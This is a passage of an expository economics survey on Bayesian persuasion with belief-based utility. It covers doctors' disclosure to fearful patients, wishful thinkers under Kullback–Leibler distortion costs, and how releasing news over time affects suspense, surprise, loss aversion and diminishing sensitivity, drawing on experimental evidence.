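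At 0.8 he is fear-avoidant, and no plan can both attract him and lead to treatment. His right to stay away protects him from the threat, but it also means that none of the 122 treatments take place. Because his payoff includes his dread, this right raises his payoff even though it lowers his chance of surviving.

The table also suggests that a doctor may achieve more by making treatment easier than by choosing what to tell the patient. If the patient has to listen, reducing the cost of treatment from 0.8 to 0.77 makes him fear-reactive and raises the number of treatments from 122 to 204.

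### Why comfort needs a promise

The promise of comfort after the test persuades the patient to take it only if he trusts the doctor to keep that promise. Once he has taken the test, she no longer needs to reward him and would rather frighten him into treatment. In the worked case, switching from comfort to the warning would raise treatments from 122 to 240. A patient who foresees this expects only 0.907 from the test, so he refuses it. Without commitment, the doctor can't get any fear-avoidant patient to take the test.

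Warning the patient in advance avoids this problem, because a fear-reactive patient who takes the test after a warning is already pessimistic enough to accept treatment. The doctor therefore gains nothing by saying more.

For consultations that the patient can refuse, the 2024 version of the paper concluded that the doctor could carry out the best plan without binding herself to it, but the September 2026 version proves that she must be able to bind herself whenever that plan reveals anything. At a treatment cost of 0.73, for example, she attracts the patient by promising comfort, which leads to 59 treatments. Once he has arrived, a harsh warning would lead to 223. If she couldn't bind herself, he would expect that warning and stay at home.

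The threat of disclosure has a weakness too, since it works only if the patient believes the doctor will carry it out. A patient who has refused the test can't have the treatment, so nothing the doctor tells him affects his survival. Chen's doctor is therefore indifferent between carrying out the threat and staying silent, which is enough for the proofs. But if she cared even slightly about his feelings, she would stay silent, and a fear-avoidant patient who knew this would refuse the test. In this respect, she would save fewer lives than Chen's doctor unless the clinic required her to explain the prognosis to everyone who declines.

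### Telling the two kinds of patient apart

Chen's doctor knows φ and the patient's cost of treatment, so she knows whether fear will make him act. Research on cancer suggests that the effect of fear is hard to predict. *What do people fear about cancer?* (2016) notes that some studies find that fear deters people from screening, some that it motivates them, and some that it does both. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* (2019) describes Andersen and colleagues' study of 6,512 women, in which those with moderate worry were more likely to have yearly mammograms, while severe worry may have been a barrier. In a Swedish survey, *Cancer Worry Distribution and Willingness to Undergo Colonoscopy* (2022), people with high worry were more likely to intend to have a colonoscopy, and willingness rose with the hypothetical risk of cancer.

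Chen's model can explain the effect of risk. The patient in the worked case is fear-avoidant when his chance of being sick is 50 percent, but he would be fear-reactive if it were above 60 percent, because he would then have less hope to protect by refusing the test. The effect of worry is harder to interpret because worry could reflect a high perceived risk, a grim view of the prognosis or a more concave φ, which have different effects in the model. The Swedish survey also measured only intentions.

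Suppose the doctor doesn't know her patient's treatment cost and has to choose between the warning designed for a cost of 0.73 and the comfort designed for 0.8. If she warns a patient whose cost is 0.8, he refuses the test. A patient whose cost is 0.73 will still take the test if she comforts him, but she gets 122 treatments per 1,000 instead of the 223 she would get with the warning. She should warn only if the chance that her patient is fear-reactive, with a cost of 0.73, is above 55 percent.

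The doctor may also be wrong to assume that φ is concave. In the raffle experiments, most participants wanted to know, and most preferred signals that were precise about good news. Chen allows for this with a φ that is concave for poor prospects and convex for good ones. A patient with this φ takes the test partly out of curiosity when he is optimistic. If he is also fear-reactive, the doctor doesn't need to say anything before the test and never has to comfort him after it. If he is fear-avoidant, she needs to speak first only when he is pessimistic. Her best signal after the test may include a third message, which gives him news that he enjoys but can't use.

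### Other prognoses and other facts

The model allows only two prognoses without treatment, whereas real ones vary with the stage and type of disease. Since the patient cares only about his expected survival, adding more prognoses would not change his decision rules, but it would limit what the doctor could make him believe. The comforting signal in the worked case leaves 12.2 percent of sick patients certain that they will die without treatment. If only 5 percent had a prognosis that bad, no honest signal could make 12.2 percent certain of it. The doctor would have to group the 5 percent with patients whose prospects were somewhat better, and the news would no longer divide cleanly into exact and vague.

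The conflict between testing and treatment also depends on what the doctor's information is about. Good news about survival without treatment makes the test less frightening but the treatment less attractive, while good news about survival with treatment encourages both. Chen shows that when the uncertainty is about survival with treatment, the doctor should give all her information before the test, making bad news exact and good news vague.

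Suppose untreated survival is 0.2, treatment costs 0.3, and treated survival is either 0.95 or 0.25. Patients take the test, and accept treatment if sick, when they put the probability of the higher figure at 50.2 percent or more. If their prior is 40 percent, the doctor can raise 80 percent of them to that belief without any threat or promise about what she will say later. A doctor who can speak about either the diagnosis or the treatment's effectiveness would therefore do well to start with effectiveness. Chen also considers a doctor who can make the diagnosis less precise, as in the tests that Schweizer and Szech design.

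### The ethics of the threat

The doctor threatens to give a patient who refuses testing true information about a disease he may have. The threat works only because he would rather not hear it, and the European convention on medical information protects that wish. She could argue that anyone who refuses a test should understand the risk, but if she meant the information to help him decide, she would give it to him before he decided instead of holding it back as a penalty.

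The patient in the worked case is worse off, by his own valuation, for meeting the doctor. His expected payoff falls from 0.927 to 0.921, even though his overall chance of survival, counting the possibility that he is well, rises from 86 to 92 percent. Whether the threat is justified depends partly on whether his dread should count. In Chen's model the patient has two selves, one who chooses about the test while feeling dread and a later one who cares only about survival and the cost of treatment. By the later self's standard, the plan raises his payoff from 0.860 to 0.869. A doctor can appeal to that gain if she thinks fear distorts his judgment, but not if she regards his peace of mind as part of his welfare.

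A separate objection to the promised comfort is that, for 78 of every 1,000 sick patients, the doctor withholds a fact that would have led them to accept a life-saving treatment. She never lies about her plan, and a patient who hears the comforting message correctly believes that his prognosis is 91 percent likely to be good, but some patients die because of what she withholds. Schweizer and Szech's vague test, by contrast, mostly harmed healthy people, who planned for an illness they didn't have. The doctor can argue that her patients would otherwise not have taken the test at all. That defense fails for any patient who would have agreed to full disclosure, so she would need good evidence that a patient is fear-avoidant before promising to comfort him.

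## Receivers who adjust their beliefs to feel better

All the receivers so far, even the frightened patients, have updated by Bayes' rule. But in the experiments on wishful thinking, participants too often mistook threatening patterns for safe ones. A patient like them could fully understand the doctor's message and still end up more hopeful than it justifies. In lecture slides on the subject, Leahy says a model of such people needs some benefit from beliefs apart from their accuracy, and some constraint on choosing them.

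In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) study people who get utility from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. They show that such people may procrastinate, favor evidence that confirms their views and become polarized. Economists have since studied Bayesian persuasion with this kind of wishful thinker as the receiver. The sender still follows Bayes' rule, commits to a signal and knows how the receiver will distort the information.

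### Choosing a belief

Let ν be the belief that Bayes' rule gives the receiver after a message, and η the belief he adopts instead. The model measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

C(η, ν) = Σ η(ω) ln[η(ω)/ν(ω)],

where the sum runs over the states. This is zero if the two beliefs are equal and positive otherwise. Small distortions are almost free. If the accurate probability of high risk is 50 percent, believing 40 percent gives a divergence of 0.02, while believing 10 percent gives 0.37. The divergence is infinite if η gives any probability to a state that ν rules out, so nobody can argue with a conclusive result.

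The receiver chooses an action a and a belief η together, to maximize

E_η[u(a, ω)] − C(η, ν)/ρ.

The first term is the payoff he looks forward to. The parameter ρ measures how wishful he is, and is unrelated to the earlier ρ for discomfort at changing one's mind. As ρ approaches zero, the penalty for distorting his beliefs becomes prohibitive and he is Bayesian.

To solve this, fix an action and write Z_a for E_ν[exp(ρu(a, ω))]. Define the belief

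η_a(ω) = ν(ω)exp(ρu(a, ω))/Z_a,

which gives extra weight to the states where the action pays well. Substituting it into the receiver's objective gives

E_η[u(a, ω)] − C(η, ν)/ρ = (1/ρ) ln Z_a − C(η, η_a)/ρ.

Only the last term depends on η, and it is zero when η = η_a. So if he takes action a, he adopts the belief η_a, and the action is worth (1/ρ) ln E_ν[exp(ρu(a, ω))] to him. He takes the action with the highest value. That action also has the highest expected payoff under the belief he adopts.

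This formula is the optimistic counterpart of Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, which make a person like information because it ends her doubts. The wishful thinker is psychologically information-averse because information he can't use only makes it harder for him to be optimistic. Formally, his payoff from a fixed action is the logarithm of a linear function of ν, so it is concave in ν.

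### A treatment that is harder to sell

Suppose treatment gives a patient a certain payoff of 0.6. Going without it gives him 1 if his risk of illness is low and 0 if it is high. A Bayesian patient accepts treatment once the probability of high risk, ν, reaches 0.4.

For a wishful patient with ρ = 2, treatment is still worth 0.6, because its payoff is certain and there is nothing to be optimistic about. Refusing is worth ½ ln[(1 − ν)e² + ν]. The two are equal when

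ν = (e² − e^1.2)/(e² − 1) ≈ 0.64.

At that point he can accept treatment and admit that his risk is probably high, or refuse it and believe that the chance of high risk is only 19 percent. If he refuses, he anticipates a payoff of 0.81 but incurs a penalty of 0.21 for distorting his belief.

A health agency wants as many people as possible to accept treatment, and the prior probability of high risk is 0.3. Its best signal raises some patients' accurate belief to the threshold for accepting treatment and lowers the rest to zero, so the share who accept is 0.3 divided by the threshold.

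| Wishfulness ρ | Accurate belief at which he accepts treatment | What he would believe there if he refused | Agency's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 37% |

Telling everyone the truth would achieve 30 percent, so the agency gains little from designing its message when the public is very prone to wishful thinking.

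The agency may not know ρ. When the threshold is 0.64, aiming for a belief of 0.7 lowers its success rate only from 47 to 43 percent, but aiming for 0.6 persuades nobody. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* uses this asymmetry to design a learning procedure for a sender facing a receiver who underreacts to evidence. The sender starts with evidence stronger than necessary and weakens it in small steps. Its total loss over T rounds grows no faster than log log T.

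### A gamble that is easier to sell

With the same numbers, wishful thinking helps a sender who is promoting the risky option. Suppose a deposit pays a saver 0.6 for sure, and a fund pays 1 if it does well and 0 if it does badly, with a prior probability of 0.3 that it does well. A Bayesian saver buys the fund if she thinks this probability is at least 0.6, so the fund's seller can persuade her half the time. A wishful saver with ρ = 2 buys when the accurate belief is only 0.36, because he has convinced himself that the probability is 0.81. The seller can therefore persuade him 83 percent of the time.

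With two states and two actions, wishful thinking always favors an action with both the highest possible payoff and the widest gap between its good and bad payoffs. This is because a receiver who could believe anything would imagine himself getting the highest payoff, and the gap determines how much he gains from each bit of optimism.

When one action's payoff varies more across states but another action offers the highest payoff, ρ determines which of the two the receiver favors more than a Bayesian would. Suppose option A pays 1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, while option B pays −0.2 and 0.9. A Bayesian chooses B if the probability of the second state is at least 0.75. At ρ = 1, this threshold falls to 0.70 because B's payoff varies more. Once ρ exceeds about 11, the threshold is above 0.75 because A offers the highest payoff.

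In all these examples, the best signal for a wishful receiver has the same form as the standard one, with a different threshold. The form can change if the sender doesn't know which outcome the receiver regards as the best case.

### Prevention, financial advice and voting

The first application is preventive health care. An agency informs people about their risk of infection, which is either low or high, and wants as many as possible to take a preventive treatment. The treatment has a known cost and is worth taking only if the risk is high. Skipping it offers the best possible payoff and the widest range of payoffs, so wishful thinking always works against the agency.

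Suppose infection lowers a person's payoff by 2, the risk of infection is either 10 or 90 percent, and a treatment lowers the payoff by 0.5 but prevents 80 percent of infections. A Bayesian accepts the treatment when the probability of high risk is at least 27 percent, and someone with ρ = 2 accepts it when that probability is at least 69 percent. If the treatment prevented every infection, these thresholds would be 19 and 47 percent. Doubts about the effectiveness of a treatment such as a vaccine therefore discourage a wishful person more than a Bayesian. These results assume that the treatment is the cautious choice. Wishful thinking could make it easier to promote an experimental cure that has a small chance of restoring full health.

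In the second application, a broker earns a flat fee if a client invests. The client invests everything or nothing, and neither a Bayesian nor a wishful client would invest without advice. The broker's best policy is to say only whether the return is above some cutoff. A Bayesian client invests only if the average return above the cutoff is at least zero. A wishful client invests only if the average of exp(ρ × return) over the same returns is at least 1, which is always easier to satisfy because the exponential function is convex.

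Suppose returns are spread evenly between −100 and +50 percent. A broker can recommend the investment to a Bayesian client whenever the return is above −50 percent. She then invests 67 percent of the time and breaks even on average. If the client is wishful, with ρ = 2, the broker can recommend anything above −75 percent. She then invests 83 percent of the time and loses about 12 percent on average when she does. This may help explain why some advisory firms cater to biased customers, but a broker who also cared about keeping clients would have a reason to recommend the investment less often.

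In the third application, a politician tries to persuade voters to accept a proposal. The voters all agree that it should pass in only one of two states, but they differ in how much they care about adopting a good proposal versus rejecting a bad one. These preferences are symmetric around the median voter's, everyone is equally wishful, and everyone votes sincerely. The politician does best by making the median voter just willing to approve. That message also produces the greatest possible disagreement, because it divides the voters as evenly as possible and each side adopts beliefs that make its own vote seem better.

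Suppose, for example, that three voters put weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on adopting a good proposal, with ρ = 2. If the accurate belief, which Bayesian voters would all hold, is that the proposal is 50 percent likely to be good, the most eager voter thinks it 82 percent likely and the most reluctant thinks it 18 percent likely.

The result is limited in two ways. First, the signal narrows the gap between these two voters on average. If the prior is 0.3, the gap is already 57 points before the politician's signal. The signal widens it to 64 points with probability 0.6, and otherwise proves that the proposal is bad, which closes the gap. The average gap is therefore 38 points. Second, the model assumes that each voter forms beliefs as if his own vote settled the outcome. If all three voters expected the proposal to pass, they would all want to think it good, and the gap after the politician's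 favorable message would be only 20 points.

In each application, distortion depends on ρ multiplied by the payoffs, so it should grow with the stakes. The experiments give only weak support for this, since larger possible losses did not significantly increase wishful thinking.

### What stops people from believing anything

The Kullback–Leibler cost is a convenient way to limit distortion, but there are others. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) models the same trade-off with a more general measure of statistical distance. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), a person can raise the probability of any state without penalty, up to a fixed multiple of its accurate probability. If the multiple is 2, the patient in the worked case refuses treatment until the accurate probability of high risk reaches 0.7, and he is certain that his risk is low whenever that probability is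 0.5 or less. With the Kullback–Leibler cost, he always keeps some doubt. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) describes a formula that includes the Kullback–Leibler cost as a special case and also covers people who give the objective probabilities too much or too little weight.

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that distorted beliefs are harmful only because they lead to worse decisions. In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker apply this idea to someone who underestimates how much work a project needs. She enjoys the prospect of an easy job, does too little now and has to rush later. A little optimism is worthwhile because the pleasure grows in proportion to the error, while the loss from a slightly wrong plan is tiny. With the squared planning loss used for the genetic test, being 1 percentage point too optimistic leads to a loss of 0.0001,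 and being 10 points too optimistic leads to a loss of 0.01.

In the treatment decision, suppose the patient gives equal weight to the payoff he looks forward to and the average payoff he will really get. Treatment gives him 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If he refuses, he may as well be certain that his risk is low, since further optimism doesn't change his decision. He then gets 1 + (1 − ν), so he refuses until ν reaches 0.8. If the real payoff counts twice as much, the threshold falls to 0.6.

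The two theories therefore differ on what makes people realistic. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people become more accurate when mistakes matter more. The wishful thinker with a Kullback–Leibler cost judges each action by his distorted belief, so he never counts the real loss from a mistake. In the experiments, much larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking overall. This is evidence against Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, although some participants may have been unable to see the patterns any better. Their theory fits the behavior of untested people at risk of Huntington's disease better, since most of them planned as if they were not carriers.

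### Telling avoidance from distortion

The same motive can make people refuse information and distort what they already have. Suppose the patient in the worked case has ρ = 4 and can take a free, perfect test. If he chooses by the payoff that includes his optimism, going untested is worth 0.91 to him, compared with 0.88 for taking the test. He refuses the test, although it would raise his real average payoff from 0.70 to 0.88. We can't infer from the refusal alone that he distorts his beliefs, since a frightened Bayesian might refuse too.

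His treatment decision doesn't reveal it either, because he acts exactly like a risk-loving Bayesian whose payoff is exp(ρu). A researcher could tell the two apart by asking each how likely he is to be at high risk. If the accurate probability were 50 percent and ρ = 2, both would refuse treatment, but the risk-lover would report 50 percent and the wishful thinker 12 percent. Requiring treatment would provide a further check, because the wishful thinker's payoff would no longer depend on his risk and he would have no reason to distort his belief about it.

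Salonia proposes a test that uses only choices. In the earlier example, a donor enjoys thinking that her gift will arrive, and the share that arrives is either 0.2 or 0.8. If a report makes the lower share 80 percent likely, the expected share is 0.32, and she would plan to give 6.9 of her 10 units. But if she expects to talk herself into believing in the higher share, she knows she will give 8.75. An experimenter can offer her the report alone, or the report with a chance to fix in advance what she will give after each result. If she accepts only the second offer, she wants the information but doesn't trust herself to give what she planned. If she refuses both, she probably dislikes the information itself.

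An investor might show the same desire for commitment by checking the market only after handing her trades to an adviser or an algorithm. Salonia also cites Derksen and colleagues (2025), who found that medical appointments make people at risk more likely to get tested. This is weaker evidence of distortion, because an appointment commits a patient to getting a result but not to a particular way of acting on it.

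The test works only for people who foresee that they will distort their beliefs and regard this as a mistake. The wishful patient would choose the same action in advance as he does after the message, so he would never pay to commit himself. Finding no demand for commitment therefore doesn't show that beliefs are accurate.

### Whether more disclosure helps

The harm that information can do depends on the direction of the bias. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states and an action that pays 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. Doing nothing pays 0, so the action is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 60 percent likely. Suppose a favorable message makes the good state 56 percent likely, but the receiver overreacts and believes it is 62.5 percent likely. She acts and loses 1.7 on average across both messages, whereas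 with no information she would have done nothing and received 0.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves that persuasion never leaves a receiver worse off than no information if she moves only part of the way to the correct posterior. But more information can still be worse for her than less. In Whitmeyer's example, a receiver who moves halfway gets an average payoff of 5 from a signal that leads to correct posteriors of 0 or 3/4. If a more informative signal splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8, she fails to act when the correct posterior is 5/8, and her average payoff falls to 4.6.

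Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that convert correct posteriors into beliefs in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information is never harmful and sometimes useful. The theorem doesn't directly cover wishful thinkers, because their distortion changes with the payoffs. Within a single decision problem, though, their distortion is fixed, so a sender can use a method from de Clippel and Zhang (2022), summarized in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025). The sender works out how the receiver will act at each correct posterior and then solves the usual persuasion problem.

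The table shows real average payoffs in the two worked cases, leaving out any pleasure from optimism.

| Decision | Receiver | No information | Sender's best signal | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, 30% chance of high risk | Bayesian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Treatment, 30% chance of high risk | Wishful, ρ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Fund, 30% chance of doing well | Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
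| Fund, 30% chance of doing well | Wishful, ρ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The wishful patient gets a better outcome than the Bayesian because he is harder to convince, so the agency has to give him stronger evidence. But by his own reckoning, which includes his optimism, he was better off uninformed (0.85, against 0.81 when informed). If he could refuse to listen, the agency's success rate would fall from 47 to about 38 percent. By contrast, weak evidence is enough to sell the wishful saver the fund, and he would do better if the seller said nothing.

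Full disclosure gives the best outcome in every row because people can't distort a belief when they are certain of it. This strengthens the case for requiring a fund's seller to disclose everything, since allowing selective reports could leave wishful savers worse off than having no reports. Full disclosure is less help to the patient with ρ = 4, who would benefit most from a conclusive test but won't agree to take one.

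## Releasing information over time

Most of the senders discussed so far sent a single message. Chen's doctor could speak twice, but the patient had a decision to make between the two messages. If the receiver instead has nothing to decide and will eventually learn the truth, the sender controls only how her beliefs change before then.

For example, an applicant has an even chance of getting a university place, and the official letter arrives tomorrow. A friend in the admissions office can give her a hint today. Like most of the earlier senders, he commits to a rule for his hints before he learns the decision.

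If the applicant has only anticipatory utility, her feelings each day depend only on what she believes that day. The beliefs that make her feel best on average today will do the same on every later day, so the friend can tell her everything he wants to on the first day. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) contrasts this case with one in which feelings come from changes in belief. The path her beliefs take then matters, because good news today leaves less good news for tomorrow. Three models of such feelings lead to different advice for the friend.

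### Suspense and surprise

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, study people who follow sports or read mystery novels for the excitement of finding out. Suspense comes from expecting one's belief to move soon, and surprise comes from its having just moved. Let ν_t be the belief in period t. With two states, and leaving out a constant factor, their main version is

suspense in period t = √(E_t[(ν_{t+1} − ν_t)²])

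surprise in period t = |ν_t − ν_{t−1}|

where E_t is the expectation given what the person knows in period t. She adds these up over all periods. A rise and a fall of the same size count equally.

If the truth must come out by the end, revealing everything at once gives the least possible suspense and surprise. Every plan that ends with the truth has the same expected total variance of belief changes, which is ν(1 − ν) at the prior. Suspense in each period is the square root of that period's expected variance. Because the square root is concave, the sender maximizes total suspense by spreading the variance evenly across periods. For the applicant, the total variance is 0.25. If the friend stays silent, all of it comes with the letter, and she gets √0.25 = 0.5 units of suspense. If his hint moves her belief to 0.15 or 0.85, half the variance comes today and half tomorrow, and she gets 2 ×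 √0.125 = 0.71 units. Surprise is greatest if his hint moves her belief to 0.25 or 0.75.

Over many periods, the best plan for suspense produces plot twists that become rarer and larger. In a ten-chapter mystery that starts with even odds on the butler's guilt, chapter 2 has a 15 percent chance of a twist that moves the reader's belief by 38 percentage points, while chapter 10 has a 2.6 percent chance of one that moves it by 97. A soccer match would work this way if the last team to score won and the goalmouths shrank as the match went on.

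Spreading information over time can conflict with keeping the outcome uncertain. A longer playoff series releases information more slowly, but it also makes the stronger team more likely to win. Ely and colleagues calculate that the most exciting length is best-of-five if the stronger team wins 70 percent of games and best-of-23 if it wins 60 percent.

Some evidence supports these definitions. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) found that suspense and surprise partly drove demand, using nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of television audiences for English Premier League soccer. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that people's responses in a task based on blackjack also fitted the definition of suspense.

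### Loss aversion and news all at once

The applicant has more at stake than most mystery readers, and a fall in her chances may hurt her more than an equal rise pleases her. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, model people who are loss-averse in this way. In such models, people get news utility, which depends on whether their beliefs change for the better or the worse. In the linear version with two outcomes, a rise of d in the chance of the better one is worth ηd, and a fall of d is worth −ηλd, where η measures how much news matters and λ > 1 measures loss aversion.

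Because posteriors average to the prior, expected rises equal expected falls. Each is therefore half the average size of the change, and the expected value of news in any period is

−½η(λ − 1) × average size of the change in belief.

The loss-averse applicant wants her belief to move as little as possible in total. With two outcomes, this total is what Ely and colleagues call surprise, so she ranks all plans in the opposite order from someone who loves surprise. Learning everything at once is best for her because her belief then moves directly to its final value.

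Kőszegi and Rabin also let news matter less when the outcome is further away. Suppose the friend's hint is correct with probability q, and a change in belief today counts γ times as much as one tomorrow. The hint helps her only if γ < 2(q − ½). If γ is 0.6, the hint must be right more than 80 percent of the time. A weak hint disturbs her today without making tomorrow's letter much less of a shock. If γ is below 1, she would most prefer to learn the whole truth today.

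When they wrote, they knew of no direct test of whether people dislike getting news in pieces. They cite experiments in which people repeatedly bet on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times as much. Participants bet less when they saw the result of every round than when they saw only the total for three rounds. In a later experiment, most of this difference came from the frequent feedback rather than the chance to change bets more often. In another, the difference was larger among professional traders than among students.

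### When the answer depends on what she hopes for

The linear model leaves out an old idea from psychology, that each additional unit of gain or loss has less effect than the one before. Duraj and He call this diminishing sensitivity. It implies that good news feels better when it is split into two smaller pieces, and bad news feels worse.

Suppose a rise of d in the applicant's chance of a place is worth √d and a fall of d is worth −√d, so there is no loss aversion. If she hears nothing until the letter, her average payoff is ½√0.5 − ½√0.5 = 0. Suppose instead that the friend always gives an encouraging hint if she has a place. If she doesn't, he tells her so with probability 2/3 and gives the same hint with probability 1/3. The encouraging hint raises her belief that she has a place from 0.5 to 0.75.

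| Outcome | Probability | News utility with the hint | With the letter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a place | 1/2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.71 |
| No place, and she hears today | 1/3 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| No place, after an encouraging hint | 1/6 | 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0 |

The reverse of this plan delivers bad news in pieces. Her belief moves first to 1 or 0.25 and then to the truth, and her average is −0.20.

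The next table compares the friend's options under all three models. The loss-averse column sets η = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 1.

| Belief after the hint | Suspense | Surprise | Loss-averse, linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no hint) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 or 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 or 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.31 | 0 |
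| 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |

Good news in pieces and bad news in pieces differ only in the square-root column. Duraj and He prove that for someone who has diminishing sensitivity and dislikes losses at least as much as she likes equal gains, getting bad news in pieces and good news all at once is always worse than learning everything in one go.

Good news in pieces is better than one-shot news if diminishing sensitivity is strong enough compared with loss aversion. With square roots, some size of hint always beats one-shot news. In another example, a rise of d is worth 3d − d² and a fall is worth −(4d − d²). The slopes at zero differ by 1, which measures loss aversion, and the coefficients on d² add up to 2, which measures diminishing sensitivity. Since 1 is less than 2, one-shot news is not the best plan. The best hint moves the applicant's belief to either 0 or 0.75, which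 gives her an expected value of −0.19, compared with −0.25 from one-shot news. If she were more loss-averse, the friend should make the encouraging hint stronger, so that fewer rejected applicants hear it and are disappointed later.

With more days, the sender works backward. He finds how much news utility the receiver can expect on the last day at each belief, adds her news utility from the day before, takes the concave envelope of the sum, and repeats for each earlier day. With two states, he never needs more than two messages a day. In one five-period example, falls count 1.5 times as much as rises. In the good state, the receiver's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.56, 0.63, 0.72, 0.83 and finally 1. In the bad state, it follows the same path until a random period, when it drops to zero.

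The steps are unequal because the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. If the sender could choose her beliefs freely, he would give all the bad news on the first day and divide the good news into five equal steps. But if she knew this plan and heard no bad news on the first day, she would be certain of the good state, and later good news would not please her.

### Game shows and political debates

Many events depend on a series of smaller ones. Duraj and He imagine a debate that candidate A loses as soon as she makes a gaffe. Each minute without a gaffe is slightly good news for her supporters and slightly bad news for her opponent's. If both groups have diminishing sensitivity and are not too loss-averse, A's supporters will watch live and her opponent's will read the result the next morning. Some news outlets could cover every minute for the first group, and others could report only the outcome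 for the second. In the other two models, and with concave anticipatory utility, which candidate a person supports does not affect this choice.

The same reasoning applies to game shows. Suppose viewers share a contestant's hopes, and she has an even chance of winning $100,000 over five rounds. In a "sudden death" format, she must win all five rounds, with an 87 percent chance of winning each. In the other format, she needs to win only one round, but her chance in each is 13 percent. The two formats produce the same suspense and surprise. But if viewers feel gains and losses as the square root of each change in her probability of winning, with no loss aversion, watching sudden death gives a viewer an average utility of 0.64, while watching the other format gives −0.64 and looking up the result gives 0. If losses count twice as much as gains, the figures are 0.24, −1.68 and −0.35.

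The sizes of these numbers depend heavily on the square root, which gives tiny pieces of news a large effect. A viewer whose contestant loses in the final round still ends with a total of 0.28, because the four small celebrations outweigh the final disappointment. The ranking of the formats is more credible than the exact totals. Duraj and He add that the vast majority of game shows resemble sudden death, but they give no count, and producers could have other reasons for preferring that format.

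### A kind friend who gives false hope

So far the friend has kept to his rule. Suppose instead that he can't commit to it, and he knows that the applicant has no place. If he tells her today, she gets −0.71. If he gives the encouraging hint, she gets 0.5 today and −0.87 tomorrow, a total of −0.37. He would therefore rather mislead her, even though he cares only about her and takes tomorrow's disappointment into account. The hint gives her 0.5 today, and falling from 0.75 tomorrow hurts only 0.16 more than falling from 0.5.

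She understands this, so she ignores encouraging hints, and her average falls from 0.20 to 0. Duraj and He prove that this happens whenever gains and losses are symmetric and sensitivity to gains diminishes. Although she and the sender want the same thing, she does no better than if they could not communicate, however many days they have to talk.

Stronger loss aversion can restore communication by making false hope more harmful. Let falls count λ times as much as rises. For an encouraging hint to be credible, the friend must be willing to tell a rejected applicant the truth, and for it to leave some doubt he must also be willing to encourage her. He must therefore be indifferent. If the hint raises her belief to x, this requires

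√(x − 0.5) − λ√x = −λ√0.5.

The equation has a solution with x between 0.5 and 1 only if λ is above 1 + √2 (about 2.41). At λ = 3, the solution is x = 0.78, and the friend encourages 28 percent of rejected applicants. The applicant's average is −0.56, compared with −0.71 if the friend said nothing.

A more loss-averse person can therefore be better off. The applicant gets −0.49 at λ = 2.4, where no hint is credible, but −0.44 at λ = 2.5, where a hint is credible. If the friend could commit, greater loss aversion would always make the applicant worse off.

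More days help only up to a point. At λ = 4, the friend can raise the receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.64 on one day and to 0.82 on another, but no third hint would be credible. The second step has to be larger than the first because the friend is more tempted to give false hope as the receiver's belief rises. The receiver already faces a large disappointment if the news is bad, so raising her belief a little further adds less to the pain.

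A mystery writer who wants to surprise readers must also commit to a plan. The best plan includes some dull books in which the obvious suspect did it. The writer would be tempted to drop these, but then readers would expect a twist and would not believe the early clues. A writer who wants to create suspense doesn't face this temptation, because under the best plan for suspense every book is equally suspenseful.

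### What people choose

Duraj and He list two studies in which people preferred to learn everything at once, controlling for when they learned it, and four with evidence against such a preference. They suggest that diminishing sensitivity could explain the disagreement. Under diminishing sensitivity, releasing all the news at once is neither the best nor the worst plan, so its appeal depends on the alternatives. Because the theory is compatible with either result, the mixed evidence supports it only weakly.

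The direction of skewness is a sharper test. In the raffle experiments by Masatlioglu and colleagues, most participants chose a clue that confirmed half of all wins over one that confirmed half of all losses. The square-root model predicts the opposite. It values the clue confirming losses at 0.21, almost exactly the best hint possible, and the clue confirming wins, which delivers bad news in pieces, at −0.21. Nielsen's subjects, however, preferred news with the skew that Duraj and He predict.

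A later experiment also supports giving good news in pieces. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) had 125 students each pick one of three boxes. The computer then opened the boxes a minute apart, and students chose whether theirs came first or last. If one box held $10, students who chose last saw their chance of winning either rise from 1/3 to 1/2 or drop to zero when the first box opened. If two boxes held $10, their chance either fell from 2/3 to 1/2 or rose to 1.

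Among students with a strict preference, 61 percent wanted their own box opened last when there was one prize, and 59 percent wanted it opened first when there were two. The square-root model predicts both majorities. Suspense and surprise can't explain the reversal because the two situations are mirror images. Kreps and Porteus's preferences can't explain it either. A simple wish to know early could explain the majority's choice with two prizes but not with one.

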